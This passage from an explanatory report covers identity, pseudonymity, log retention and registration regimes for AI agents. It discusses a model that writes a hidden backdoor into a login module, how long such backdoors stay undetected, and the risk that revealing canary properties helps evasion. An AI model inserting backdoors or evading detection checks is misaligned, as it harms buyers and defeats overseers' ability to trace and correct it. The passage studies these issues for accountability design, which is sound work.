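Flanagan notes that a service can confirm an agent's authority without knowing who granted it. An openable pseudonym, for example, hides a name until somebody has a good reason to learn it. An issuer checks the nurse's passport and certifies a different key for each site. Each certificate contains her name, encrypted so that it looks different every time. The sites cannot match her visits, but if A17 commits fraud under one pseudonym, whoever holds the opening key can decrypt the name. In this simple design, the issuer can also link her pseudonyms because it certified them all. A group signature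 can avoid this because it proves that some registered member signed, but only the holder of the opening key can find out which one.

With selective disclosure, the nurse can prove one fact from a document and withhold the rest. The issuer hashes each fact together with a long random number, called a salt, and signs the list of hashes. To prove that she is over 18, the nurse reveals that fact and its salt, and the site checks that their hash is on the list. Without salts, the site could discover her birthday by hashing all 36,500 or so dates in a century and comparing the results with the list. The same attack works on an agent's log if it stores an unsalted hash of a short text, such as the name of a disease. Two sites could also recognize the same signed list, so the nurse needs either a newly salted and signed list for each site or a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a valid signature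 exists without revealing it.

Whoever holds the opening key could misuse it, so the issuer can split it between several parties and delete the original. Suppose the key is 7. The issuer picks another secret number, 3, and calculates 7 + 3*x* for *x* = 1, 2 and 3, keeping the remainder after division by 11. It gives the results to three parties:

- the market gets 10
- a court gets 2
- a privacy ombudsman gets 5

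Any two of the three parties can recover the key. The market and the court subtract 10 from 2 to get −8, which is 3 modulo 11, and then subtract 3 from 10 to get the key, 7. The market alone learns nothing about the key, because all 11 possible keys fit its number equally well. If each party would independently agree to 5% of improper requests, at least two would agree to only about 0.7% of them. This protection disappears if one government can give orders to all three.

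The parties should not reassemble the key, because anyone who saw it could decrypt the name behind every pseudonym. In threshold decryption, each party instead applies its share of the key to one encrypted name, and the combined results reveal only that name.

| Technique | What it hides | Who cannot see it | Who still can |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key for all sites | The nurse's name | Sites that don't know it already | Any site that compares records with one that knows her name |
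| Separate openable pseudonyms | Her name and the link between her visits | The three sites | The holder of the opening key, and the issuer in the simple design |
| Selective disclosure | Every fact except the one she proves | The site that asked | The issuer that checked her documents |
| Split opening key | The name behind a pseudonym | The market, the court or the ombudsman alone | Any two of them together |

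None of these techniques hides the task itself. A17's operator and vendor still receive the travel dates and the medical condition. Two sites might also recognize the nurse from an unusual request, even if she uses different pseudonyms.

### How long to keep the logs

The EU AI Act sets a minimum period for keeping some logs, while the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how long organizations can keep personal data. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, high-risk systems must record events automatically (Article 12). Their providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise (Articles 19 and 26).

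These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, 2026 and postponed them, according to the law firm Cooley. They will apply to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III from December 2, 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They will apply to high-risk systems embedded in products from August 2, 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

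Article 5 of the GDPR lets an organization keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose of the processing requires, without setting a number of months. Article 17 gives people a right to erasure unless EU or national law requires the organization to process the data or someone needs the data for a legal claim. A company can therefore normally keep the logs for the first six months and obey both laws, but it needs a reason to keep them longer.

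The AI Act's logging duty probably doesn't cover A17, because writing login modules is not a listed high-risk use, though it would normally cover an agent that screened the nurse's job application. The market therefore has to choose its own retention period. If people found half of the remaining hidden backdoors every two months, one in eight would still be hidden after six months, and one in 64 after a year. To investigate those few, the market would have to keep everyone's transcripts, including the ones that contain the nurse's medical and career plans.

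The market could instead delete different records at different times. It could keep signed deliveries, certificates and log heads for several years, delete prompts and saved web pages after six months, and preserve a full record when it receives a complaint. If a buyer discovered a backdoor after a year, the market could still prove whose key had signed the module, but it probably couldn't establish why the model wrote the backdoor. Any remaining records that the market could link to a person would still be personal data, so they would need a deletion date too.

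### Framing an honest operator

Suppose operator 52 is honest, but a competitor steals A17's private key and uses it to sign the backdoored module. The signature passes every check, so it counts as evidence against operator 52. The operator then has to show that it did not sign the module, but the thief may have erased the evidence from the operator's computer, and the vendor holds the records of the operator's model calls.

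Severe sanctions also make framing more attractive. If the market keeps operator 52's deposit and permanently excludes the operator, the competitor has eliminated a rival by stealing one key.

For the procedure to be fair, the market should first give operator 52 the module, the signature, the certificate and the revocation list as it stood on the day of delivery, so that the operator's own expert can repeat the checks. If an AI auditor judged the code, the operator also needs the auditor's report, prompt and model version. Some evidence, such as the full list of properties used in canaries, would help others evade detection if it became known. An independent reviewer could examine that evidence on the operator's behalf, but the market should not exclude anyone on secret evidence alone.

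Operator 52 also needs a chance to answer before any permanent sanction. The market can freeze payments in the meantime and ask the vendor to preserve its records before they expire. Someone who did not run the investigation should make the final decision.

How much proof the market needs depends on the sanction. Let *p* be the probability that the operator is guilty, *B* the harm from letting a guilty operator go, and *C* the harm from punishing an innocent one. Punishment does less expected harm than inaction when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or

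p > C / (B + C)

Suppose a one-week payment freeze would cost an innocent operator $50 and prevent $450 in losses caused by a guilty one. The market should freeze payments if the probability of guilt is above 10%. If permanent exclusion would cost an innocent operator $18,000 and prevent $2,000 in losses caused by a guilty one, the threshold for exclusion is 90%.

If one in five earlier cases with a valid signature involved a stolen key, the signature alone would support a probability of about 80%. That would justify the freeze but not the exclusion. A canary match alone would support a much lower probability if it came among hundreds of false matches. The market also has an incentive to underestimate *C*, because the operator bears that cost, so an outside body should set the thresholds.

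Finally, the overseer should record every request it makes to open a pseudonym or search a vendor's records in a tamper-evident log that someone else runs. Each entry should give a case number, a legal basis and the name of the person who approved the request. The holders of the split opening key could refuse any request that comes without proof that it was logged. An auditor could then look for improper requests, and the nurse could find out after an investigation whether anyone had opened her pseudonym.

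### State registration in China

Whoever issues identities can also refuse or revoke them. If every market required a certificate from the same issuer, operator 52 could lose all its work through one mistaken revocation.

China has built much of a state-led system for identifying agents, but it does not yet require every agent to register. In June 2026 it released GB/Z 185, a series of seven standards that gives each agent an identity code. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) describes how a registration provider verifies an agent, creates an account, assigns the code and issues credentials. The provider can suspend or revoke the registration. Agents must authenticate each other before they interact.

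The ministry says each identity code belongs to exactly one agent and makes that agent traceable, but a copy of the agent may carry the same credentials. Agents had received more than 2,000 codes by July, according to CCTV News' *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026). The standards are only guidance for now, but China's standards agency plans to make the identity-code standards mandatory after trials, according to SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*, a briefing for European companies and standards bodies.

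Separate rules on "distributed digital identity" take effect on March 1, 2027. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于印发《分布式数字身份互通互认应用规定》的通知* (2026) lets people, public bodies, companies and industrial devices apply voluntarily for an identity on a state-planned blockchain. Article 34 encourages but does not require the use of these identities for AI agents. The agency's explanation, *《分布式数字身份互通互认应用规定》答记者问* (2026), lists finance, tax, transport and customs as areas for trials, but not agents.

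The rules include some privacy protections. Article 38 bars companies that provide identity services from unnecessarily linking a user's identifier to the user's other accounts with them, and from using identity checks for profiling or targeted marketing. Article 43 provides for selective disclosure. But Article 8 requires every participating institution to use the service that the Cyberspace Administration authorizes. Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *China* (2026) warns that permanent identifiers could make it far easier for the authorities to connect a person's finances, movements and online activity, and objects that the rules create no independent oversight. Article 37 requires identity authorities to handle complaints promptly, but the text sets no deadline and provides no independent appeal.

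Under this system, selective disclosure could hide the nurse's details from a travel site, but not from the authority that verified her identity. The pseudonymous commentator City Zero similarly argues in *An AI Identity Card Is Not About Identity. It’s About Accountability* that making agents transparent to a central authority does not make that authority accountable to the public.

### Vendor registries and open federations

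Vendors can also run registries, sometimes with a public body. In autumn 2026, Alibaba Cloud and CNNIC, which manages China's .cn domain names, launched AI Agent Trust Infrastructure. It is separate from Nguyen and Husain's similarly named prototype. According to IT168's *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台* (2026), the registry ties an agent's identity to the domain name system, backs it with certificates and records registrations in a public log. People can use such a log to detect that someone changed a registration, but not to tell whether a refusal or revocation was fair.

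A vendor that runs both the registry and the computing service that agents run on can quickly stop a harmful agent. It could also favor its own customers or shut out a competitor's agents. Operators can escape an unfair vendor by moving to another registry, but only if the services they work with accept that registry.

In an open federation, each organization certifies its own agents and decides whose certificates to accept. No single member can exclude operator 52 everywhere, but a careless or dishonest member can certify A17 under a false name. An honest newcomer also needs other members to accept its certificates. If two or three large markets offered most of the work, rejection by them could be almost as damaging as removal from a state register.

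### When agents should have to identify themselves

*AI agents cannot be governed without their own digital identity* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, argues for a dedicated EU identity system for agents because rules on their behavior are unreliable if nobody can trace actions to an identifiable agent. A voluntary register would tend to miss the agents that investigators most need to find, because A17's dishonest operator would have no reason to join. A legal duty to register could change this if markets had to reject unregistered agents. It would do less to stop an operator that borrowed someone else's identity or dealt only with services that did not check.

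Universal identification would also affect people who pose little risk. Flanagan mentions people who use agents to navigate websites that a disability makes difficult to use, to look for affordable housing, or to manage a medical condition. If their agents had to identify them before reading a public page, the site would gain little protection and could build a record of their private concerns.

Rules can be stricter where the stakes are higher. China's May 2026 guidelines for agents, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, provide for registration with regulators, testing and product recalls in sensitive sectors. For everyday entertainment and office work, they rely on companies' own assessments, platform rules and industry self-regulation.

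If the task market likewise limited unidentified agents to low-risk jobs, it would have to account for their combined risk, because 9,000 agents that could each cause $10 of damage could cause $90,000 in total. It could cap the combined value of their unfinished jobs and require an openable pseudonym or a verified operator for anything above the cap. The nurse could still use an unidentified agent to compare flights.
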